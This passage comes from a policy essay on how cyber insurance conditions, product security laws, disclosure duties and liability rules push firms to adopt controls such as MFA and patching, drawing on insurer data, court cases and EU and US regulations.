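In 2019 Coalition, which sells cyber insurance to small and midsize businesses, offered to halve the deductible, up to a saving of $10,000, for customers that required MFA on their business email and still lost money through a hijacked email account. Insurance Journal reported that such hijackings caused about 36% of claims by Coalition's customers and cost more than $160,000 on average. Coalition therefore had good reason to want MFA, but the customer's reward was small. If a firm has a 2% chance of such a loss each year, a $10,000 saving is worth $200 a year.

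Discounts have the same weakness. US customers paid $2.75 billion for 4 million policies in 2020, according to regulators' figures quoted in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* (Woods, 2023). That is just under $700 a policy, so a 10% discount would save the average customer less than $70. The insurer can't afford to send an inspector for that money either. Refusing cover is a much stronger threat, especially to a firm whose customers require it to be insured.

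During the policy year, the insurer can scan the customer's internet-facing systems for free and send an alert when it finds a dangerous flaw, including one that appeared after the policy started. Small firms often have nobody to act on the alert, so the insurer Coalition also runs a support desk that helps them fix the flaws it finds, according to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an association of insurers.

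After an attack, the insurer may rely on an exclusion, a clause that removes certain losses from the cover. If the customer gave false answers, the insurer can instead seek rescission, which cancels the policy as though it had never existed. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compared three early policies and found that all three excluded losses from a failure to maintain and upgrade security. These exclusions later became rare, partly because brokers and their clients preferred broader cover with fewer duties.

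### From a question to a condition

*Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (Woods and Moore, 2019) drew on interviews with nine underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and on what terms. Brokers were sending clients to whichever insurer had the least demanding application, so insurers that asked hard questions lost business. A practitioner told Woods that filling in the forms was about "how to lie the least". An earlier study cited in the paper found that 45% of the pricing formulas filed with US regulators did not take security into account.

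Ransomware made this way of doing business very expensive. Data breaches had mostly affected firms with a lot of personal data, but a ransomware gang can extort money from any business that needs its computers. US regulators reported a 400% increase in ransomware incidents, and three of the four largest cyber insurers were losing money on their policies.

Howden, a broker, recorded a 32% increase in cyber insurance prices in the year to June 2021, according to ITPro's *Cyber insurance premiums increased by a third in the last 12 months*. Sophos reported that a broker at Marsh put the average increase at 128% in September 2021. Insurers also lowered the maximum they would pay to public bodies and some riskier industries, and set separate limits for ransomware, according to CyberScoop's *Cyber insurance premiums rise as ransomware, hacks continue, GAO finds*.

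Cover was scarce, so brokers could no longer easily find a less demanding insurer. In October 2021, PropertyCasualty360's *For cyber insurance, it's MFA or the highway* warned brokers that clients would need MFA for remote access at their next renewal. According to *Increases in Cyber Attacks Make Cyber-Resilience Controls a Must*, Marsh published a list of twelve key controls in March 2022 and described certain controls as a minimum requirement for cover. The list included MFA, EDR, patching and tested backups.

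Insurers took two to three years to settle on requiring MFA after ransomware began to rise in 2019. The requirement then spread quickly because each customer faced it at their next annual renewal.

Insurers had little claims evidence to guide them. *Effectiveness of Security Controls* (Seymour and Woods, 2024), a presentation to US insurance regulators, quotes an insurance professional whose company overhauled its approach to ransomware after heavy losses in 2020. The professional said the new approach came "from my understanding and not from real data". But waiting for good data would have taken years, and there were sound technical reasons to expect MFA on remote logins to help.

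### Firms that adopted MFA and firms that lost cover

Most surveys of how customers responded come from companies that sell security products. Delinea, which sells login security, found that about 96% of companies bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos, which sells EDR, found that 76% had invested in their defences to apply for insurance. Pain and Romanosky cite both surveys as evidence that insurance improves security. The surveys suggest that applying prompts spending, but the product might be anything from MFA to a new email filter, and some firms would have bought it anyway.

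Small firms were a long way behind. In a 2022 survey by the Cyber Readiness Institute, 54% of small and medium-sized businesses said they did not use MFA, according to Insurance Journal's *What Cyber Underwriters Miss* (2022). That survey covered businesses in general, many of which had presumably never applied for cyber cover. (A popular claim that 96% of insurers require MFA is best ignored. Secret Double Octopus' *No MFA, No Policy* could not find it in any publication by Marsh McLennan, its supposed source, even though Secret Double Octopus sells MFA and would benefit from the figure.)

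None of these surveys measured MFA use among the same applicants before and after insurers began requiring it. Such a comparison would still be misleading if it followed only the firms that kept their insurance. Suppose 1,000 firms have cyber cover, 400 of them use MFA, and every insurer then starts to require it.

| Response of the other 600 (invented figures) | MFA among firms still insured | MFA among all 1,000 |
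|---|---|---|
| 500 add MFA, 100 lose cover | 100% | 90% |
| 300 add MFA, 300 lose cover | 100% | 70% |
| None add MFA, 600 lose cover | 100% | 40% |

In every row, an insurer looking at its own customers would conclude that the condition had succeeded completely. In the last row, however, the condition has made no one more secure, and 600 firms no longer have insurance to help them recover.

Insurers did refuse some applicants. Allianz turned down an airport that had weak backups and lacked MFA for remote access, according to Pain and Romanosky. They also describe a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used a large broker's records to compare firms that meant to apply for cover in 2021 and 2022 with firms that got it. Firms with better answers on the broker's security survey were more likely to get cover.

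A mass exit seems unlikely, at least among brokers' clients. ProgramBusiness' *More Clients Are Buying Cyber Insurance* reports that the share of clients with cyber insurance rose slightly in most industries in 2022. New buyers could have offset some refusals, but probably not 600 departures for every 1,000 policies. Larger firms' response was therefore probably closer to the first row than the last. How many of them installed MFA because of the insurer is less certain, since ransomware attacks alarmed customers as well as insurers.

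### Do the controls that insurers want reduce claims?

The most detailed public analysis is *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company. It matched clients' security questionnaires with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the claim rate of firms without the control by the rate of firms with it. If 6% of firms without a control had a claim and 3% of firms with it did, the ratio would be 2. A ratio below 1 means that firms with the control had a higher claim rate.

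| Control, by the firm's own account | Share of firms with it | Claim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on systems | 96% | 5.58 |
| Managed administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced endpoint security, a forerunner of EDR | 82% | 2.23 |
| Monitoring centre with alerts | 88% | 2.19 |
| Target of 7 days to patch high-severity flaws | 24% | 2.19 |
| Target of 7 days to patch critical flaws | 53% | 1.57 |
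| MFA for all remote logins | | 1.25 |
| MFA for all administrator accounts | | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most critical data and systems | | 0.84 |
| All three kinds of MFA | | 1.44 |

Firms with all three kinds of MFA were about 31% less likely to have a claim than firms without them. Partial MFA made little or no difference. Marsh McLennan sensibly treats the ratio of 0.85 for MFA on administrator accounts as no discernible effect, though taken literally it would mean 18% more claims.

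Partial MFA may do so little because an attacker needs only one unprotected account. Suppose an attacker has working passwords for 20 of a firm's accounts, picked at random. If 90% of the firm's accounts have MFA, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 opens with a password alone. At 99% coverage, the chance falls to 18%. Real attackers do better than random because they look for accounts the firm forgot. One incident responder told Insurance Journal about companies that had turned on MFA but let accounts that didn't support it log in another way.

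The questionnaire is one reason some companies adopt MFA only partially. Scott Stransky, who runs Marsh McLennan's cyber risk research, said many companies put MFA on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The highest ratio in the table, 5.58, is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares the 96% of firms that enforced secure settings with the 4% that didn't, and those few were probably badly run in other ways. The patching figures also look odd, because a fast target for critical flaws has a lower ratio than one for the next grade down, when it ought to matter more. Perhaps a seven-day target for less severe flaws is mainly a sign of an unusually well-organised firm. The British data on claims by holders of Cyber Essentials certificates have the same problem. Marsh McLennan also earns money from selling insurance and security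 advice, though a seller would be unlikely to choose a finding that MFA often fails.

Studies based on outside scans do not rely on customers' own answers. Seymour and Woods report that Coalition's policyholders were 33% more likely to claim if they had one unresolved critical flaw. Those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.7 times as likely to claim, and those with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were 4.7 times as likely. Seymour and Woods concede that attackers may target such devices because they are popular, not because they are insecure. Seymour works for Coalition, which uses scans as a selling point.

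One insurer reported that ransomware-related claims fell by 65% between April and September 2020, and attributed the drop to scanning its customers for the weaknesses that gangs exploit. A drop that large is encouraging when attacks were rising elsewhere, but without the number of claims or a comparison group of unscanned customers, we cannot tell how much of it was due to chance.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) uses the accounts of the 20 largest US cyber insurers to compare their loss ratios, meaning claims and legal defence costs as a share of premiums. The gap between the best and worst quarter of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, and the paper attributes part of the difference to required controls. But insurers did not generally require MFA until late 2021. The better results in 2020 more likely came from picking safer customers or from luck,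 which can have a large effect when each group contains only five insurers.

### Two customers without full MFA

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. ICS's chief executive had to sign a separate form attesting to the company's use of MFA, according to JD Supra. The $1 million policy began on 4 April. In May a ransomware gang attacked ICS, apparently for the second time in two years (Reed Smith, 2022).

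After investigating, Travelers alleged that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall, not its servers or other systems, according to Browne Jacobson. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reported that Travelers sued for rescission on 6 July and said it would not have issued the policy had it known. Seven weeks later ICS agreed to void the policy from its first day, which removed cover for every loss, including those MFA would not have prevented. Because the two sides settled, no judge decided how much MFA a firm needs before it can truthfully say it uses MFA.

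The city of Hamilton, Ontario, lost its claim because of a policy exclusion, which can apply even when the policyholder has given no false answers. Ransomware hit the city in February 2024. Its policy excluded losses when the absence of MFA was the root cause of the breach, according to Global News (2025), and the city had not finished rolling out MFA. CP24 (2025) reported that an outside review commissioned by Hamilton found the refusal consistent with the policy.

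CHCH put the refused claim at C$5 million, although headlines suggested that the refusal cost Hamilton the whole C$18.3 million it had spent on recovery. If CHCH's figure is right, taxpayers would have paid more than C$13 million even if the insurer had honoured the claim. The exclusion could still have given the city a strong reason to finish the MFA roll-out, if the people in charge of the budget knew about it.

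Refusals like these are uncommon. According to Pain and Romanosky, the broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 claims and found that 92% of the losses customers reported fell within their cover. Insurers depend on brokers for business, and brokers avoid insurers known for refusing claims. Woods points out that insurers will therefore often pay even when an exclusion strictly applies. This helps victims, but it makes the threat of refusal less believable to a firm deciding whether to finish its MFA project.

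Under a clause used by Chubb, a large insurer, the customer bears a share of the loss if attackers use a flaw that the customer has left unpatched. That share grows in steps at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. A gradual penalty is easier to enforce than refusing to pay anything, because a firm that is slightly late loses only part of its cover. But most exploited flaws are under attack within a month of disclosure, so the first step comes very late.

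### Can insurers do a regulator's job?

Woods and Moore concluded in 2019 that cyber insurance was "a weak form of governance". Insurers rarely included basic security obligations in contracts, and their discounts were tiny compared with the cost of most controls. A discount for firms that already have good security also rewards them for something they had done anyway.

The MFA condition partly answers this. Woods himself argued in 2023 that ransomware had ended the race to the bottom, because careless insurers lost the most and many had to restrict cover or leave the market. By 2026 he worked for Coalition, a company in the group he expected to thrive, but his argument fits the events of 2020 to 2022 well.

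Strict insurance conditions may not last. According to Woods, early profits in cyber insurance attracted newcomers who copied rivals' prices and asked applicants few questions, and prices fell in real terms from 2008 to 2018. Higher prices have since restored profits, which could attract similar newcomers. The card networks avoid this problem by sharing one security standard that no bank can undercut, but Woods and Moore think a similar agreement among insurers would probably break competition law. They suggest that government could instead set minimum standards for assessing applicants. That would maintain some pressure for better security when prices fall, but it would also give the regulator much of the work that insurance was supposed to spare it.

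Economists also worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the damage. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* models a firm's choices mathematically and finds that insurance usually reduces its effort to prevent attacks but improves its response to them. Ning found no sign in the broker's data that firms became riskier after they bought cover. However, his data cover 2019 to 2022, when insurers were getting stricter, and firms might behave differently once renewal is easy again.

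A different kind of moral hazard affects the criminals. Critics say that insurers drove up ransom demands by paying too readily. Woods cites a 2021 paper from the defence think tank RUSI for this charge. Insurers reply that the payments saved businesses from closing. Both claims can be true, because a payment that rescues one firm also funds the gang's next attack. Some insurers stopped covering ransoms.

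Insurers should be learning from claims which defences work, but they have been slow to do so. They treat claims data as a trade secret. In the US, they also tend to put lawyers in charge of investigating an attack to keep the findings out of any later lawsuit, which can also keep the findings from underwriters. According to Ning, insurers still rely heavily on what applicants say about themselves, even though outside security scores may predict claims better. Not every insurer has access to those scores.

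Insurance conditions can only affect firms that have insurance. According to GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021), the share of one global broker's clients with cyber insurance rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, so more than half still had none just before the conditions tightened. Take-up is lower among small firms, and 36% of small and medium-sized UK businesses said the cost put them off. Small firms have the most to gain from an insurer's advice but are the least likely to get it. Many existing customers don't use the advice either. In a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their policy came with free help to manage risk, or did not realise that it did.

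### Insurance and the three-day rule in 2026

CISA's three-day patch rule binds only federal agencies, but insurers often borrow government standards when they assess applicants. Two days after CISA issued the rule, Rosanes (2026) predicted in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* that underwriters would measure applicants against it. Insurance applications already place heavy emphasis on patching speed. AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos worried insurers, who had long assumed that most flaws would stay obscure.

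A condition that literally required patching within three days would exclude a large part of the market. In Marsh McLennan's data, only 53% of firms even aimed to patch critical flaws within seven days. Those data are several years old, but the record of federal agencies suggests that many firms would miss a three-day deadline today. Insurers that insisted on it would lose customers or receive many untrue answers.

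Insurers could reasonably apply it to a few exposed devices. According to claims data that Rosanes cites, nearly three in four ransomware attacks in 2025 began with a virtual private network (VPN), the gateway staff use to reach a company's systems from outside. One type of device accounted for almost half of ransomware claims. The average claim rose 16% to $508,000, so preventing even a few of these attacks can save an insurer enough to pay for a lot of scanning.

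Insurers could also respond to AI-found flaws by covering less. They most fear a single flaw in a common product that lets attackers hit thousands of customers at once. Pain and Romanosky explain that this fear already leads insurers to set low limits and exclude some kinds of loss. Ning also found that insurers control their exposure mainly by capping cover, and that they adjust prices little to reflect a firm's security. A lower cap protects the insurer but gives the customer no particular reason to patch.

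A yearly questionnaire is badly suited to flaws that become dangerous within days. A better method would combine scans with a version of Chubb's clause that has a shorter deadline. When CISA lists a flaw that attackers are using, the insurer could scan for it and alert the affected customers. A firm that left an exposed gateway unpatched for two weeks after the alert would bear part of any resulting loss. Two weeks is much longer than CISA's rule allows, but about a month shorter than the wait before Chubb's first step. The insurer would also need to offer hands-on help, because a small firm that depends on an outside IT contractor may not be able to meet even that deadline alone.

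## Product security laws, disclosure duties and liability for harm

A legislature can bind every firm in a market, including those that make the software and devices everyone else has to patch, whereas insurers can set conditions only for firms that want cover. Legislatures have four main legal tools, which begin to apply at different points.

| Tool | Example | When it begins to act |
|---|---|---|
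| Product rule | UK ban on default passwords | Before a maker may sell the product |
| Duty to run named controls | New York's MFA rule for financial firms | On a fixed date, whether or not anything has gone wrong |
| Duty to disclose | US breach notification laws | When a firm learns of a breach or an attack |
| Liability | EU Product Liability Directive | After somebody has suffered harm |

### Default passwords in Britain

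In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders, mostly by trying about 60 common factory logins. The obvious and cheap remedy was to stop using shared default passwords, but the UK took more than seven years to require it. The government published a voluntary code for device makers in October 2018 and said in January 2020 that it would legislate. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the rules took effect on 29 April 2024.

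Makers of connected consumer products must now give each device its own password or have the user choose one, publish a way to report security flaws, and say how long they will supply updates. Each maker writes its own statement of compliance. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The duty to publish a reporting route is the easiest to check from outside, because anyone can look at a maker's website. Copper Horse, a security consultancy, does this every year for the IoT Security Foundation. It found that just under 10% of makers had a reporting route in 2018 and 27% had one in 2022. Some makers published one well before the deadline, but most still had not done so two years after the government promised a law.

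Early adoption by manufacturers can't all be credited to the UK. California required better device passwords from January 2020, and a European technical standard published that year had much the same provisions as the UK code. Copper Horse's survey also covers manufacturers worldwide, including some that don't sell in Britain.

The ban also does nothing for devices already in people's homes. If owners replace a fifth of their cameras each year, and every new one complies, it takes two and a half years to replace half of the old cameras and four and a half years to replace 90%.

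### The Cyber Resilience Act's first deadline

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers nearly all software and hardware that can connect to a network or another device, including products for businesses. It entered into force in December 2024, but its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must ship products without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

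The duty to report began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Until then, companies had disclosed flaws mainly through voluntary sharing, according to *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). Makers now have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it without the system owner's permission. The law firm Freshfields explains that severe incidents include events that could let malicious code into the product or its users' systems, as when an intruder tampers with a maker's updates.

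Suppose a camera maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its cameras. It has to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. If neither ever does, the 14-day period never starts, so the reporting rules set no deadline for repairing the flaw.

The report goes through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A national incident response team receives it and passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The duty covers products already on the market. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a maker doesn't have to report attacks it already knew about before 11 September, but it does have to report attacks it learns of from then on, even if the flaw is old.

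A software maker that finds a flaw in its own tests and decides not to fix it doesn't have to report it until an attacker uses it. Sistany argues that this is true of every EU reporting duty on software makers, because regulators can see an attack but can't see a company's list of unfixed bugs. A compliance specialist objected that makers have a good reason to fix such flaws early, to avoid the rush to report within 24 hours. Sistany accepts this but thinks it mostly changes which flaws a maker fixes first. The number it can fix before a release still depends on how many engineers it has.

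Sistany understates the CRA's later duties by describing them as only requiring a process. The ban on shipping known exploitable flaws applies to the product itself. It will be hard to prove what the maker knew. A maker could also comply by testing less so that it knows of fewer flaws, which is why Sistany wants an independent record of findings before any such duty begins. CISA's central dashboard provides something close to this for federal agencies, but no European regulator receives a similar feed from software makers.

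### The first weeks of reporting

The platform opened on time, but makers had little chance to practise. ENISA named the national teams only a week beforehand, according to *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026) on the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. The site also reported that the platform's address and user manual came out the day before the duty began.

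The first version of the CRA Single Reporting Platform can't accept reports automatically from companies' own systems, so companies must type each one into a web form (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to submit the report again.

Few companies had prepared in response to the announcement alone. The day before the deadline, 21 months after the law entered into force, *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) from Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, reported that only three in ten companies were ready. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source bodies in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the CRA, up from a year earlier. Greenbone sells vulnerability scanning and gains from alarm about the deadline,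 but it didn't run the survey.

Being unprepared does a company no harm until attackers exploit one of its products, and ENISA advises manufacturers to register only when they have something to report. But companies do need to settle in advance who decides whether a hint from a customer is a reportable event, as the German engineering site ingenieur.de stressed in *CRA-Meldepflicht* (2026). If nobody has that job, the 24-hour reporting deadline may pass while the message sits in a support inbox.

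In a first assessment of the new duty on 1 December, the German government said that reporting was working but that there were gaps in testing bodies and capacity, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The shortage of testing bodies matters more for 2027, when some higher-risk products will need an outside assessment before sale. It will be harder to find out how many makers failed to report when they should have, because ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028 and will be based on the events that makers did report. Comparing makers' reports with CISA's KEV catalogue would help, because a product on sale in Europe that appears in the catalogue should usually have a matching report if its maker learned of the attacks after 11 September.

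A bill before the German parliament would give the federal cybersecurity office (BSI) its legal basis for supervising products under the CRA. According to *Cyberresilienz-Gesetz* (Seyfferth, 2026), the bill was still a draft on 1 November, although two relevant dates had already passed, and 141 new posts were planned for the BSI. A German manufacturer that ignored the September deadline therefore had little reason to expect a quick fine.

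### Naming the control

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses to use specific cybersecurity defences. Its cybersecurity rule, Part 500, took effect in March 2017 and gave firms until March 2018 to require multi-factor authentication (MFA) for anyone accessing their internal networks from outside. An amendment in November 2023 extended MFA to everyone who uses any of a firm's information systems and gave firms until 1 November 2025 to comply.

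The amended rule has two important exceptions:

- A firm's security chief can approve a different control in writing if it is at least as secure, and must review that decision every year.
- A firm with fewer than 20 staff, under $7.5 million in yearly New York revenue or under $15 million in assets needs MFA only for remote access and for privileged accounts, such as administrators'.

The largest firms have also had to run EDR and central logging since May 2025. Every firm must state each year whether it complied, in a filing signed by its top executive and its security chief.

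In December 2021, well over three years after the first MFA deadline, DFS told the industry that MFA weaknesses were the security gap attackers most often exploited at financial firms. Some firms had covered their main network but not their cloud email, and others still required only a password for old systems or outside contractors.

Penalties also came late. DFS brought its first case under the rule in July 2020 and obtained its first penalty, of $1.5 million, in March 2021, four years after the rule took effect. A month later a broker, National Securities Corporation, agreed to pay $3 million. DFS found that the firm hadn't fully implemented MFA and had wrongly certified compliance, which gave other firms a much stronger reason to check their own certifications before signing them.

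It is hard to tell how far the penalties raised adoption. DFS usually looks closely at a firm after an attack, so its cases are weak evidence of how common the failures were. Insurers also began to demand MFA in 2021, and many of the firms DFS regulates buy cyber insurance. The best guess is that the 2018 deadline led firms to adopt MFA partially, and that penalties and insurers together pushed them towards full coverage. A fair test would compare the share of accounts that a password alone can open at New York lenders and at similar lenders in states without such a rule.

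### A European deadline that most governments missed

The EU's NIS2 directive requires firms in energy, transport, health and other important sectors to manage their security risks, and its list of measures includes multi-factor authentication "where appropriate". A directive generally binds firms only after their member state has written it into national law. NIS2 entered into force in January 2023, and governments had until 17 October 2024 to pass those laws. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 member states because they still hadn't notified it of complete national laws.

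Germany was one of them. Its parliament passed the law on 13 November 2025 and it took effect on 6 December, according to the German law firm SZA's briefing *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). That was nearly 14 months after the deadline and almost three years after the directive was adopted. The main duties were already public, so a cautious firm could have started work in 2023, but one that waited for a binding national law had more than a year of extra time.

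The delay lengthened the rule-making stage. The CRA partly avoids this problem because it is a regulation, so it binds companies in every member state from the same day. It still depends on national authorities for enforcement, where Germany was again late.

Reporting rules have also multiplied. A maker of hospital equipment might have to report one attack under the CRA as a manufacturer, under NIS2 as an important company and under EU data protection law if patients' data leaked. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that nobody has aligned these regimes, so the thresholds and recipients differ. According to SZA (2026), the Commission's proposal to amend NIS2 again would require a firm hit by ransomware to say, on request, whether it paid, how much and to whom. This would help researchers studying ransomware, since firms often keep payments secret.

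### Making firms tell their customers

A duty to disclose breaches should encourage firms to prevent them, because it makes a breach more embarrassing and expensive, but it doesn't require any particular defence. It also lets customers protect themselves. California's law, the first in the US, took effect in July 2003 and required firms to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians of a large theft that also affected people elsewhere. Dozens of other states then passed similar laws, the last being Alabama in 2018.

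States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare them. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used consumers' identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Their method controls for fixed differences between states, such as California having more fraud to begin with, and for nationwide changes in each period.

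In a simplified example, two states each start with 80 identity theft reports per 100,000 people. The first passes a law and rises to 94, while the second has no law and rises to 100. The second state's rise suggests that the first would also have reached 100 without the law, so the law cut identity theft by 6%. Comparing only the first state's figures before and after the law would suggest that the law made identity theft worse.

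The estimated reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches was 6.1%. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect, so the result depends a good deal on the later years. The true effect could well be larger. Big firms that had to notify Californians often notified everyone, which would have helped people in states without a law and narrowed the gap between states. A notice also tells people to check their accounts, so some thefts that would have gone unnoticed are counted. But the estimate could also be too high, because the states that legislated early may have been fighting identity theft in other ways.

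Even a reliable estimate of 6% wouldn't show that firms had adopted better defences. Customers who receive a notification letter can freeze their credit or cancel a card, which could reduce fraud even if the firm didn't improve its security.

In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (2019), Murciano-Goroff used historical records of the web server software that more than 200,000 US organisations ran, and found that disclosure laws led firms to use only slightly newer versions. Web servers are one small part of a firm's security, and a newer version isn't always safer. But updating them is cheap, so if fear of disclosure had strongly motivated firms, the laws should have had a larger effect on the versions they ran.

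Disclosure laws seem to most affect firms that have just had to notify their customers of a breach, and others in the same industry that read about it. A firm that has never had a breach may not expect to have to send such a notice.

### Why software makers have rarely paid

A company that sells a car with faulty brakes can expect to pay for the injuries. Software makers have mostly avoided this for several reasons:

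- Licence terms usually disclaim responsibility for defects and cap any damages at roughly what the customer paid.
- Courts in the US generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, and most harm from software is financial.
- A criminal causes the damage, often through a flaw that the customer could have patched, so it is hard to say how much of the harm is the maker's fault.
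- Courts have often doubted that software counts as a "product" under liability law at all.

Delta Air Lines is testing the first two. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta said the failure had cost it more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited its liability to a small fraction of that. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue most of its case, including a claim of gross negligence. The case is much simpler than a typical hacking case because no attacker was involved, but it still took ten months before Delta could begin to prove its claims.

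The EU has removed some of these obstacles. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect if supplying it was within the maker's control. Courts can order the maker to hand over evidence, and contract terms can't exclude liability.

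Sistany points out that a flaw the maker had found, rated and put off fixing would be unusually good evidence for a claimant. This gives makers a reason to fix known flaws before they ship a product, but also another reason not to write them down.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. If ransomware shuts a hospital, a patient who is harmed might have a claim against the maker of the flawed software. The hospital cannot claim under the directive for its lost income, and neither can a factory that loses orders. Recovering most of the losses from the attacks described in earlier sections therefore still depends on contracts.

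Like NIS2, the directive needs national laws, so it may take effect late in some countries. Its first judgments are probably years away, and the slow preparations for the CRA suggest that few makers will change their products before then.

### Safe harbours for firms that follow a standard

Some US states reward firms for good security by protecting them from lawsuits. Ohio passed the first such law in 2018. There, a firm sued in tort over a data breach can defend itself by showing that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Utah followed in 2021 with a similar defence. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects firms only from punitive damages, the extra sum a court can add as punishment.

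Texas adapted the idea for small firms. Since September 2025, a business with fewer than 250 employees can avoid punitive damages if it had a suitable security programme at the time of the breach. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need only basics such as password rules and staff training, while larger ones need a fuller set of controls.

These laws give a firm some certainty about what counts as enough security, and cost the state very little, but they probably don't speed adoption much. A firm benefits only if it has a breach, gets sued and would otherwise have lost. If a small firm has a 2% yearly chance of a breach, one breach in ten leads to a lawsuit, and the defence saves it $200,000 each time, the protection is worth $400 a year. That won't pay for a security programme, though it might persuade a firm that already has most of one to complete it and keep good records.

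The laws also give firms a reason to write a security programme that they don't follow. Whether these firms avoid liability depends on how closely judges compare the written programme with what the firm did, and few such cases have come before judges.

### Should software makers be liable for insecure products?

The economic case for liability is strong. A software maker can fix a flaw once for every customer, while each customer can only patch its own copy. Buyers can't easily judge how secure a program is, so they rarely pay extra for a safer one, and the maker saves money by shipping early. Liability would make the maker pay for some of the damage its flaws cause.

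Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of leading to an attack that costs 10,000 customers €25,000 each, or €250 million in all. The expected loss is €5 million, and fixing the flaw before release would cost €1 million. A maker with no liability has no direct financial reason to fix it. If the maker is fully liable, its incentive depends on how much it could pay in damages.

| Invented figures | Large maker | Small maker |
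|---|---|---|
| Assets available to pay claims | €5 billion | €30 million |
| Payment if the attack happens | €250 million | €30 million, then bankruptcy |
| Expected payment | €5 million | €0.6 million |
| Worth spending €1 million on the fix? | Yes | No |

Compulsory insurance could restore the small maker's incentive, because an insurer that had to cover the whole €250 million would demand the fix. But insurers already cap their cover for mass losses of this kind. Liability would therefore work best on large companies, which also have the most customers.

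Opponents worry more about uncertainty. All large programs contain flaws, so a court has to separate flaws caused by carelessness from those a good engineer could have missed. If that line is unclear, makers will spend money on lawyers and paperwork. A hacked company seldom has evidence as clear as the payment records behind the chip-card liability shift.

*Standards for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2024) proposes that the law list specific, well-known failings, such as default passwords, for which a maker would always be liable. For less clear-cut flaws, a maker that followed recognised secure development practices would have a safe harbour. This seems the most workable version of software liability, because a court can establish fairly easily whether a product shipped with a default password, and makers would know in advance what to remove. The list would need regular updates, or makers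 would fix only the failings already on it.

Volunteers write much of the open-source code inside commercial products and give it away, and many would stop if a stranger could sue them over it. The EU therefore exempts free software developed outside any commercial activity and puts the liability on the company that builds it into a product for sale. That is fair, since the company earns the money and can test what it uses. The CRA has a middle category for organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use. These organisations have reporting duties from December 2027 but don't face the CRA's fines.

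In the US, President Biden's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop powerful software makers from disclaiming all liability by contract, with a safe harbour for those that develop software securely. Congress passed no such law during Biden's term. The Trump administration has since dropped a milder requirement that all the government's software suppliers attest to secure development. A supplier that lies in a government contract can still be liable under the False Claims Act.

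The European laws may still affect American software makers, because most would rather maintain one version of a product than two. If so, the key date is December 2027, when products with known exploitable flaws can no longer legally be sold in the EU.

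## Checking that compliance is real

A company that has to prove its security to a customer or a regulator usually supplies most of the proof itself, which leaves room for compliance that exists only on paper. US defence suppliers are a well-documented case. The government accepted their own statements of compliance for years, checked a few of them, and in July 2026 suspended its plan to have outsiders check many more.

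### Defence suppliers on their own word

Defence suppliers hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as production data for weapon parts. A contract clause gave them until 31 December 2017 to protect it by meeting NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to a timeline from the Defense Department's assessment centre, DIBCAC (2020). The standard has 110 requirements, including MFA, logging and patching. For eight years the government largely relied on suppliers to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

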